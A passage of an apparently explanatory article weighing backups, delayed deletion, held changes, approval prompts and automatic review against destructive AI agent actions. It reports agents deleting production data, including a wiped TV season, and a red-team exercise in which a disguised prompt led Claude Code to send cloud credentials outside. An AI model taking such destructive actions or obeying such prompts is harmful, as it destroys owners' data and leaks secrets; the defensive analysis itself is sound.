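The first row applies if the agent also erases the backups, or if the platform erases them along with the database. Backups that the same credential can delete still help if a disk fails, so a company can test its backups without noticing this weakness.

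Separate hourly backups lose six orders on average, or half an hour's worth. Delayed deletion usually loses nothing, but if nobody notices in time, it loses 100,000 orders. If the chance of that is 1%, the average loss is 1,000 orders. A shop would notice a missing order database within minutes, but an archive that staff open once a month could easily disappear for good. The table leaves out orders that customers couldn't place while the shop was down.

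Real recoveries are often less complete. Of the cases whose outcome Zhong and colleagues could determine, 40% involved some permanent loss, 29% took substantial work to repair, and 31% were easy to fix. People probably post more about disasters than about mistakes they fixed quickly, so the true share of permanent losses may well be lower. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that wiped a finished season, leaving the show unable to air.

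Zhong and colleagues also built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. The system protects files on the user's machine, so it would not have saved a database hosted elsewhere.

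### What a backup cannot repair

Restoring a database doesn't undo a leak of its contents. Leaked secrets accounted for 17% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues examined. A company can revoke a leaked key, but it can't retrieve data that someone has already copied. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt disguised as routine work. Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would reliably have prevented this, because the instruction came from the user.

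Sent messages and payments are also hard to reverse. If the retailer mistakenly emails every customer that their order is cancelled, it can apologize, but some will already have bought a sofa elsewhere. A bank may return a mistaken payment, though often only if the recipient cooperates. A company can hold outgoing messages and payments in a queue for an hour, but once they are sent, it needs other people's help to undo the damage. Checking these actions beforehand is therefore more useful than having a backup.

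### Which measure has the best evidence

Delayed deletion and separate backups have the strongest case as protections against accidental deletion. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club both recovered their data from copies that only their hosting companies could see, so other customers shouldn't count on having such a copy. A company can test its protection by deleting a dummy database with the agent's credential and then trying to restore it. Nobody has measured how much these protections reduce losses across many companies.

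Researchers have measured approval much more thoroughly, and most of their results show that it is unreliable when people face many prompts. Automatic review did far better in Anthropic's experiment and is probably the best supported of these measures for leaks, messages and payments, although most of the evidence comes from the company that sells it. Written instructions have the weakest evidence, because several failures are documented and nobody has measured the accidents they prevent.
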